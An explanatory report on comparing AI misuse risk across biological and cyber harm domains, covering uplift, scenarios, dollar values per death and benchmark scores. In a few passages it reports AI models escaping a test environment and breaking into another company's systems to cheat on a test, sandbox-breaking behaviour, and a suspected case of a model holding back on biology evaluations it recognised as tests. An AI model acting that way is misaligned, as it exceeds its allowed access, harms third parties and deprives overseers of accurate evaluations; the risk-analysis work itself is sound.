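# Comparing misuse risks across dissimilar harm domains for general-purpose AI models

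## What is compared and who needs the comparison

People use general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, for many kinds of work, and a few users intend harm. One might want help with a biological weapon, another with breaking into a company's network. Comparing misuse risks across domains means judging which of these dangers is greater, or which deserves attention first, even though the attackers, victims and evidence have little in common. Developers make this judgement whenever they decide what to test and what to protect against, because they have limited staff for both.

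Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. In early tests, the model answered hard virology questions better than most specialists and broke into a practice network without human help. The eight people who work on evaluations and safeguards can spend the three weeks finding out how much the virology answers would matter in a laboratory or improving the filter that catches requests for help with hacking, but they cannot do both well. Three weeks is a realistic schedule. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, first got access to OpenAI's newest flagship model on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

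### The basic terms

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says it blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get material that would help them cheat on the test. This was not misuse, because nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, but it is good evidence of what a misuser could do with such a model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as a case of both dangerous capability and misalignment.

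A harm domain is a class of harm with its own attackers, methods and victims. Releasing a pathogen and locking a hospital's files for ransom belong to different domains, even if both harm the same patients.

The baseline is the risk that would exist without the model. A hacker already has search engines, published research and ready-made attack tools, and the harm he could do with those is part of the baseline. Uplift is how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm he does. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

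Uplift depends on who the attacker is. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the attacker's money, skills and equipment to a ladder, to which a model can add rungs. A state laboratory already has most of the ladder, so a few more rungs may bring it to the gate, while a novice using the same model may still be far below. The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause. A catastrophic harm can be easier to cause than a modest one, so measuring how much a model helps an attacker does not measure how bad the result would be.

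An attack chain is the series of stages an attacker must complete, each with a probability of success given that the earlier ones succeeded. A biological attack, for example, requires planning, materials, laboratory work and release. Help at one stage may not carry through to the next. CSIS compares the protocol-writing result with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multistage task. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026, but there is still a gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

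A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio measured a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. The score is the share of correct answers among the questions the model did not refuse. An evaluator who treats the score as evidence of risk has to argue that those answers would help a particular attacker at a particular stage.

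A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has classifiers (programs that screen requests) that block software exploit writing and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it.

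The release condition is how a developer makes a model available, whether for internal use, to vetted users, through a public interface, or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

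The same set of weights can pose several different risks. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. With full production safeguards, every version refused all such requests. Anyone who calls a model "dangerous in biology" therefore has to specify the version, its safeguards and who is using it.

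### Four questions that people run together

"Which risk is worse?" can mean at least four things:

1. Which risk is larger today?
2. Which risk does the model increase most?
3. Which risk is growing fastest?
4. Which safeguard should come next?

An invented case shows how the answers differ. Suppose the developer with eight people estimates the expected harm per year in each domain (attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success) and has some way to express deaths and financial losses in the same points. For this year, it estimates 100 points for biology and 60 for cyber without the model, and 110 and 90 with it. For last year, with the previous model, it estimates 101 and 86. The team has time to build one filter, either for biology or for cyber, and has estimated how much harm each would prevent.

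| Question | Biology | Cyber | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger today: expected harm with the model | 110 | 90 | Biology |
| Increased most: harm added to the baseline | 10 | 30 | Cyber |
| Growing fastest: rise since last year | 9 | 4 | Biology |
| Next safeguard: harm the filter would prevent | 5 | 12 | Cyber |

The second and fourth answers agree here, but they can differ. Suppose that hackers' requests look so much like the daily work of security staff that the cyber filter would prevent only 3 points of harm. The biology filter should then come first, even though neither risk has changed and the second answer alone would still favor the cyber filter, because the model adds three times as much harm in cyber.

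Different evidence bears on each question, and some of it is much easier to get. Cyber has a record of incidents from which to judge the size of today's risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, that AI misuse incidents "have grown precipitously", and they name cyberattacks among the main kinds. For biology, they point instead to benchmarks on which models beat PhD-level experts. An incident count and a test score cannot be compared directly. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

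The available test scores are easiest to misread when comparing how fast risks are growing. In an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks later, did so in 53.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). On SecureBio's virology test, the newer model scored roughly three percentage points higher. Cyber risk may be growing faster than biological risk, but these results don't establish that, because the two tests have different scales and a jump in cyber capability is far easier to detect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that detecting a comparable jump in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of RAND, an American think tank, added that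 nobody can test biology from end to end, because nobody can let a test subject build a bioweapon. Evidence of a large gain in biological capability would therefore probably arrive late.

Even the existing biology tests give conflicting results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that the new model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's own High-level biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. His best guess from the data is that the model recognised it was being tested and held back. If he is right, the biology scores understate both the model's capability and how much it has grown.

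### Who compares, and for what

Developers compare risks to decide which domains to track and where to assign staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has separate sets of tests for High biological capability, Critical biological capability and Critical cyber capability. "High" and "Critical" are the company's names for two levels of danger. According to a passage of the card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI has also begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology and is working out four representative scenarios for it. None of its models has reached that level yet, so this preparation addresses the third question, about growth. A developer choosing between two filters for next week's release has to answer the fourth question.

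Government institutes have to decide which harm domains to build tests for, because tests take a long time to build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the model had to obtain an administrator's encrypted password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to remain unbeaten for at least a few months. The model's cyber safeguards were off and it faced no human defenders, so the result does not show that a member of the public could do the same to a real firm. The newest models now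 pass this test every time, so the institute must choose whether its staff should build a harder one or turn to biology.

The British government faces the same choice with larger sums. It has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Regulators can act on parts of an attack chain that developers cannot. In 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a stage where digital instructions become physical material. CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. A regulator comparing biology with cyber therefore needs to know which barriers outside the model still work and which of them a rule could strengthen. The regulator may reach a different answer from a developer even when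 they agree on the size of the risks.

Expert panels compare harm domains to steer research, and they may decline to rank them at all. The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives cyber and biology separate lists of work. Bengio and colleagues ask for harder capability tests and faster software patching in cyber. In biology, they ask for studies that measure uplift directly and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. This is enough for a funder who can pay for both lists, but it gives little help to a developer with eight people and three weeks who has to choose between them.

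### Where leading models stand in late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced it as the flagship on November 17, is also at Critical for cyber and at High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, either. The newsletter writer thezvi agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it.

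These labels come from different scales. OpenAI's cyber level concerns whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, while Anthropic's concerns the kind of weapon a model could help someone make. Each level marks a degree of difficulty within its own domain, not an estimate of harm per year. Even when both labels come from one company, "Critical" in cyber and "High" in biology don't show that cyber is the greater danger, just as the numbers alone don't show whether a category 5 hurricane is worse than a magnitude 4 earthquake.

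A label also doesn't determine how much harm a model will do after release. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two cyber levels, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), so a more capable model cannot receive a higher label. Both GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber are now rated Critical. Terra is an inexpensive model for office work that every ChatGPT Plus subscriber can use. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws and, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

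## Defining scenarios and putting deaths and money on one scale

A rating such as Critical covers every attack a model might assist, whether the attacker is a teenager with a stolen password or a government. Scenarios are easier to compare because each one specifies an attacker, a target and a method, which makes it narrow enough for someone to estimate its risk. Before comparing a biological scenario with a cyber one, an analyst has to describe both in the same terms and choose a unit for the harm.

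### What to fix in both scenarios

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, define a scenario by its attacker, target and method. They then measure harm per year against a baseline and adjust it for the release condition. Each estimate therefore requires specifying six things, including the time horizon.

Attackers are hard to match across domains. Anterola and colleagues sort cyber attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals who attack in volume up to state-level operators. They sort biological attackers into four, from a novice with basic science training up to a state programme. The tier numbers don't correspond, because the third cyber tier includes ransomware gangs while the third biological tier is a team with doctorates and a laboratory. Describing both attackers by their money, people, training and time is safer.

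The baseline should be the same in both domains, and published thresholds are a poor source for it because their baselines differ. OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for measuring help with known biological threats. Its High threshold for cyber has no such baseline, as Anterola and colleagues note, while Google DeepMind measures cyber uplift against a world "without generative AI". An analyst who copied OpenAI's biological baseline would credit a new model with everything AI has added since 2021, including what older models already provide.

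A year is a common time horizon, but some published estimates cover longer periods. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the risk stays constant, so treating the five-year figure as an annual one overstates the yearly risk almost fivefold. The analyst must also decide how long after the attack to keep counting harm, because an outbreak can kill people for years.

Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier for release conditions, set at 1 for harm through a public interface. It is less than 1 for access limited to vetted users and can be more than 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy them, retrain them and remove their safeguards. These values are the researchers' own assumptions. Biology and cyber may also need different multipliers, since an identity check that stops a lone novice may do little against a criminal group that steals a vetted customer's account.

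For the developer with eight people, a matched pair of scenarios might look like this:

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Four people with science degrees, $200,000 and a year | Four people with computing degrees, $200,000 and a year |
| Target | Residents of one city | Hospitals of one city |
| Method | Release of a known pathogen | Locking files for ransom |
| Baseline | Everything available now except this model | The same |
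| Time horizon | Attacks within a year of the model's release, harm counted for five years | The same |
| Release condition | Public interface with full safeguards | The same |

A law can give the model different roles in different harm domains. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates developers of the largest models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. In cyber, it includes only attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. A hacker who directs the model through every step therefore seems to fall outside the cyber part. Scenarios based directly on the law would compare assisted attackers in biology with autonomous models in cyber.

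### Worst cases and typical cases

The severity of the attacks chosen for a comparison can decide its result before anyone has estimated a probability. In an invented example with four successful attacks, two are biological: a small outbreak that health services contain, which costs $50 million, and a pandemic, which costs $1 trillion. The other two are cyberattacks: a ransomware attack on a mid-sized firm, which costs $2 million, and a months-long failure of the national power grid, which costs $200 billion.

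| Biology | Cyber | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Ransomware at one firm | Biology, 500,000 times |
| Small outbreak | Grid failure | Cyber, 4,000 times |
| Pandemic | Grid failure | Biology, 5 times |
| Small outbreak | Ransomware at one firm | Biology, 25 times |

Whoever pairs the worst case in one domain with a typical case in the other has already picked the winner.

Analysts can compare mismatched scenarios without meaning to, because researchers in the two fields usually frame harm differently. Anterola and colleagues make the "civilian population" the target in all their biological scenarios, since mass-casualty events are the usual framing in that field. In their cyber model, most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. They don't rank the two domains and give no harm figure for biology, but a reader who used their paper to compare the two would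 be comparing mass-casualty attacks with mostly common cybercrime.

Comparing matched pairs still leaves out how often each scenario happens. Suppose the small outbreak happens once in 20 years, while 10,000 ransomware attacks succeed every year. Typical cyberattacks then cost an average of $20 billion a year, and typical biological attacks cost an average of $2.5 million a year. A full comparison needs several scenarios in each domain, from common to extreme, each with its own probability. An analyst who has time for only one pair should choose both scenarios by the same rule, such as taking the size of attack that happens about once in a century in each domain.

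### Choosing a unit of harm

Counting deaths works well for biological misuse, though it leaves out survivors with lasting illness. Most cybercrime scores zero, because a firm that pays a ransom usually loses only money. By this measure, a poisoning that kills two people ranks as worse than a wave of attacks that bankrupts a thousand firms.

Counting only property and lost business has the opposite fault, because an epidemic among poor people would add little to the total. Dollar figures also differ in what they include. The estimate of global cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues use includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The dollar figure in SB 53 includes only property damage or loss.

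To combine deaths and money, the analyst needs a dollar value for a death. US agencies use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, values updated March 2026) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department bases this figure on what people are willing to pay to reduce risks to their lives, so it is not a price for any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death among them.

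The figure, which was $9.1 million in 2012, changes over time, and experts dispute how to apply it. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University Law School objected that the approach had "no sound rationale", according to a 2026 Federal Register notice. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission adopted the doubling in 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026.

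A more serious problem for comparing catastrophes is that the value assigned to each death comes from small risks that people run as individuals. Multiplying it by a million deaths assumes that the millionth death in a pandemic matters exactly as much as a single death on a road, and that losing so many people does no further damage to the survivors. The product is a starting point, and the analyst should list the damage it leaves out.

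The alternative is to keep deaths and money in separate columns. If one scenario is worse in both columns, it is worse whatever dollar value is placed on a death, so the analyst doesn't need to choose one. If each scenario is worse in one column, the analyst can't rank them from the columns alone. Anterola and colleagues use dollars for cyber and casualties for biology because they want to avoid a "contestable conversion parameter". They connect the two using SB 53, under which a risk counts as catastrophic at more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. But this reintroduces a conversion, because anyone who treats a biological attack at twice the casualty threshold as equal to a cyberattack at twice the dollar threshold has valued each casualty at $20 million.

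Mass manipulation can do harm that neither deaths nor money measures. A campaign that persuades a tenth of a country's voters that an honest election was stolen may kill nobody and cost no firm any money. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI currently estimates severity and probability only for the other three, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

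Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that ordinary severity scales miss such harms. They ran ten incidents through a set of rules for deciding which ones deserve an international response. Two were a flood of deepfake images made without the subjects' consent and psychological harm from conversations with AI. Neither reached level 4 ("severe") of the five-level scale in any category of harm, even though regulators had treated both as severe. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to add those scores up.

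An analyst can describe such harms in words instead. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for a Delphi study, a survey in which experts rate risks over several anonymous rounds. Their severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, and its top level includes both "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a million deaths. They concede that the two may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. This method keeps such harms in the comparison, but the ranking then depends on where somebody placed each description on the scale.

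### What published severity lines imply

Lawmakers, companies and researchers have published thresholds above which they call harm severe or catastrophic. Many of these thresholds can be met by either a number of people harmed or an amount of financial damage. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied price for a death.

| Line | People | Money | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
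| SB 53, for one incident | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | About $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | About $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" level | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion in financial loss | About $100,000 |

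These thresholds were not meant as exchange rates between deaths and money. California's legislators were deciding which risks developers must assess and report, and OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The "or" in each threshold means that either figure is enough to cross it, not that the two are equally bad. SB 53 and OpenAI also count serious injuries together with deaths, so their figures give a price per casualty rather than per death.

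OpenAI's implied price per death is especially imprecise. It would be about $22 million with 9,000 deaths and $200 billion, and $450 million with 2,000 deaths and $900 billion. The $100 million in the table comes from dividing the smallest round numbers, $100 billion by 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave no price because it referred only to harm to "many individuals".

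OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a second threshold of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in a single incident, which closely follows SB 53 and implies a value of $20 million per death. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The value per death implied by the threshold for OpenAI's legal duties therefore differs about fivefold from the one implied by its own rules.

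Some of the figures changed for reasons unrelated to the value of a life. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Halving the number of people to 50 doubled the implied price per life from $10 million to $20 million. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. At a million deaths, that change raised the implied price per life tenfold.

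Saeri and colleagues' scale does not equate casualties with dollars consistently from level to level. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses, which is about $1 million per casualty. "Severe" harm runs up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death at the upper end. These rough anchors may be good enough for putting 24 different risks on one scale, as the scale was meant to do, but not for converting deaths into dollars.

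### A worked example

The implied prices in the table differ by a factor of 1,000, which is enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose scenario A costs 2,000 lives and $5 billion, and scenario B costs 10 lives and $60 billion. If v is the price of a death, the totals are:

- A: 2,000v + $5 billion
- B: 10v + $60 billion

A and B are equally bad when 1,990v = $55 billion, which makes v about $27.6 million. B is worse if v is lower, and A is worse if v is higher.

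| Price of a death | Total for A | Total for B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (Saeri and colleagues' line) | $5.2 billion | $60.0 billion | B |
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation) | $33.4 billion | $60.1 billion | B |
| $20 million (SB 53's line) | $45.0 billion | $60.2 billion | B |
| $100 million (OpenAI's line) | $205.0 billion | $61.0 billion | A |

Using the thresholds as intended gives another set of answers. Both scenarios exceed SB 53's figures. Only A reaches OpenAI's threshold, because A's 2,000 deaths count as "thousands" but B's $60 billion loss is not "hundreds of billions". Neither scenario is catastrophic on Saeri and colleagues' scale. B's loss has no level on that scale because it falls between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion.

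If an analyst publishes only the totals, readers can't see what price per death produced them. It is more useful to publish the break-even price, at which A and B are equally bad. Readers who accept the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million can then see that B is worse and that the price would have to almost double before A became worse. Anyone who thinks $14.2 million is far too low for deaths in a terrorist attack can reject that number and keep the rest of the analysis.

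The break-even price also depends on how likely the scenarios are. The calculation above treats A and B as equally likely. If A is twice as likely as B, the break-even price falls to about $12.5 million, and A has the greater expected harm at the department's price. Probability estimates can easily be off by a factor of two, so the price of a death may not be the least certain number in the comparison.

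### Many small losses and one catastrophe

A and B are single events, but much of the harm from cybercrime comes from many small ones. Imagine 1,000 frauds a year that cost $1 million each, and a disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Both have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. The frauds happen every year, so banks can budget for them, and investigators can see whether a new safeguard reduces them. About 95% of five-year records would not include the disaster, and if it happens, it may be too large for insurers to cover.

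A rule about single incidents would not cover any of the frauds, because none comes near SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Gomez and colleagues point out that the law has no provision for adding incidents together. They contrast it with DORA, the European Union's rules on computer failures in finance, which require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Some harms cannot be divided into incidents. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and give the psychological effects of chatbots on large populations as an example. For such harms, they suggest setting a tolerated level and acting when the rate or severity changes abnormally.

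The opposite mistake is to compare a yearly total with a threshold set for a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare annual cyber harm with SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but they warn that the comparison gives only an order of magnitude, because most of their total comes from small crimes that would never reach the threshold individually. A regulator can therefore learn about the overall burden of cybercrime from their result, but very little about the chance of a cyber catastrophe.

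The frauds and the disaster have the same expected harm, but some people would give the disaster extra weight. The best reason is that damage can grow faster than the number of victims. A city's hospitals can treat 1,000 poisoned people over a year, but if they all arrive on the same night, some will die because there aren't enough beds. A catastrophe may also destroy what recovery depends on, such as electricity and trained staff. A bank can change its checks between one fraud and the next, but after a large enough disaster, nobody may get the chance to apply the lesson.

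OpenAI applies a similar preference when choosing which capabilities to track. One of its criteria for fully tracking a capability is that the severe harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. Losses that build up slowly and that society could still correct would not qualify, however large the total.

Safety engineers can express extra weight on deaths in larger accidents as a slope. They plot the number of deaths in an accident against the highest frequency they will tolerate, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The US Bureau of Reclamation has guidelines of this kind for dams, and according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of safety limits, a slope of −1 means a constant yearly loss of life. A failure that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so every death counts the same. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, and each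 death in the larger accident counts ten times as much.

An analyst can build the same preference into a ranking with an exponent. If the analyst raises the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, a thousand accidents with one death each still score 1,000 in total, while one accident with a thousand deaths scores about 4,000. Evidence about biology or cyber does not determine whether 1.2 is the right exponent.

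That arbitrariness is one objection to extra weight. Another is double counting: if the $100 billion already includes the overwhelmed hospitals and the slow recovery, the extra weight counts them twice. A third objection is moral. A person who dies in a pandemic loses no more than a person who dies alone, so moving money from common dangers to rare ones because of the weighting can lead to more deaths on average. The weight also magnifies the least certain estimates, since the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

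An analyst can answer the double-counting objection by including the follow-on damage in the harm estimate, where other people can check it, and showing the result with and without any further weight. The weight doesn't change the order of A and B if they are equally likely and it applies to the combined total, because the larger total stays larger. But it can reverse the order when one domain's harm comes mostly from thousands of small crimes and the other's from a rare disaster.

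## Reading benchmark scores and uplift trials from different domains

After fixing the scenarios and the unit of harm, an analyst still has to find out how much a model helps attackers. Most of the public evidence consists of benchmark scores, along with a few trials in which people attempt a task with or without a model. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts score about 22%. Neither the gap between 60% and 52% nor the model's lead over experts on the virology test shows whether AI is more dangerous in cyber or in biology.

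### Why 60% and 52% cannot be ranked

A virology question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A guesser would be right on average once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 tries with ten. A program typing at random on the network would practically never finish. Chance therefore explains little of either score, but it matters on other tests, such as those with one right answer out of four, where a guesser scores 25% on average.

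All-or-nothing scoring is a bigger problem for this pair, because both headline scores depend heavily on how many statements or steps must all be correct. Suppose every virology question had six statements, each judged independently. Experts who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 22% of whole questions right, and a model that judged 90% correctly would get about 53%. A modest advantage on each statement can therefore more than double the score. The network attack has 32 steps. If a model had one try per step, it would need to succeed about 98% of the time to finish 60% of its runs, and at 95% it would finish only about 20%.

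The human comparisons don't match either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virology experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. For the network attack, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* cites AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. That estimate is a length of time, not a success rate, so it can't serve as a baseline the way the 22% does in virology.

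Test makers also choose how hard to make their tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results for a group of models with downloadable weights, including the company's own model, Beam. The best models solved 31 of 50 hacking challenges, or 62%, and the best score on the text-only part of the virology test was 56.4%. But the 62% depends on the mix of 14 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert challenge. Most models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, while none solved more than six of the hard ones. The best score would have been 43% on the hard challenges alone and close to 100% on the easy ones alone.

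The tests differ most in how much of an attack they cover. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. They place the virology test at the enhancement stage, so even a score of 100% would leave the other five stages untested. The network attack test starts inside the network and ends at a protected database, so it covers most of an intrusion but not the break-in.

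Jasper Götting of SecureBio points to the same gap in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Most biology evaluations cover designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory, and he considers the operational side less well understood. Better virology scores give almost no information about that side.

### Three tests for each indicator

A risk indicator is a measurable result, such as a benchmark score, that an analyst uses in place of a quantity in a risk estimate. Drawing on earlier work on risk modelling, Anterola and colleagues ask whether each candidate indicator is unsaturated (the leading models don't yet score so high that the test can't distinguish them), whether independent groups have validated it, and whether it is relevant to the risk. The table starts from their answers and adds the latest virology score.

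| Indicator | Unsaturated? | Independently validated? | Relevant to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking puzzles | No, about 93% | Yes, several companies | Partly, single puzzles |
| CyberGym: 1,507 tasks on real software flaws | Yes in 2025, about 20% | Partly, one public study | Yes, real flaws |
| AISI's 32-step network range | Yes in mid-2026 | Partly, AISI only | Yes, most of an intrusion |
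| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes, about 61% in November 2026 | Yes | Partly, one stage |
| ProtocolQA: questions on laboratory protocols | Nearly saturated | Yes | Partly, early stages |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | No | Yes | Partly, planning |

Cybench is saturated. The best models score about 93%, so a new model can gain only about seven points, and a small gain could come from luck or a few flawed puzzles. AISI's easier tasks are saturated too. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and every leading model has solved all the basic ones since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder.

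CyberGym requires a model to produce working proof of real software flaws. The top score of about 20% comes from a 2025 study, so it is a poor guide to models from late 2026. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but on a subset of the tasks and with its own test software. That score is about four times as high, but nobody can tell from the two figures how much of the difference came from the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore exclude OpenAI's version and keep the full set of tasks as a candidate.

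They choose the 32-step range, which AISI calls The Last Ones, as their main cyber indicator. It has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and the model has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. According to AISI, the network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to it. A completed run therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack when nobody is trying to stop it.

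Sources report different results for GPT-5.5 on this range. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both give 2 completed runs out of 10, from AISI's first evaluation of the model. A later web article by AISI gives 3 out of 10, as does Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview's result also rose between AISI's reports, from 3 to 6, when AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). Chance alone could explain the change for GPT-5.5. A model with a 25% chance of completing each run would complete exactly 2 of 10 in 28% of tests and exactly 3 of 10 in 25%.

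Ten runs are too few for fine distinctions between models. Anterola and colleagues give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 56% for 2 successes in 10. The same method gives about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview's 6, so the intervals overlap. The two models' order reverses on shorter tasks, with Digital Watch reporting that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Skill at separate tasks and the ability to connect them in one long attack may develop at different speeds.

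The range could also saturate soon. Mythos Preview finished a second AISI range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra has already beaten AISI's newer Zero Energy network in every attempt.

In biology, the Virology Capabilities Test does best on saturation and validation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%, which leaves room for better models to score higher, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI have all used the test. Its weakness is relevance, because it consists of questions about laboratory work and doesn't require anyone to carry out that work.

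The questions in ProtocolQA cover more stages, but the best models are nearing the maximum score. OpenAI has acknowledged that the long-form questions, which cover planning in particular, are saturated. Anterola and colleagues also list newer tests, including one in which models predict what a genetic sequence does. Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on that test, but only Anthropic has used it. No biology test on their list is at once unsaturated, independently validated and broad enough to cover the whole chain.

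Cyber evaluators have less reason for confidence than the table suggests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many companies' cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly connected to empirical evidence. Evaluators can judge an indicator relevant because it resembles an attack, even if nobody has checked whether models that score higher on it cause more harm.

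### Three ways of putting scores on one scale

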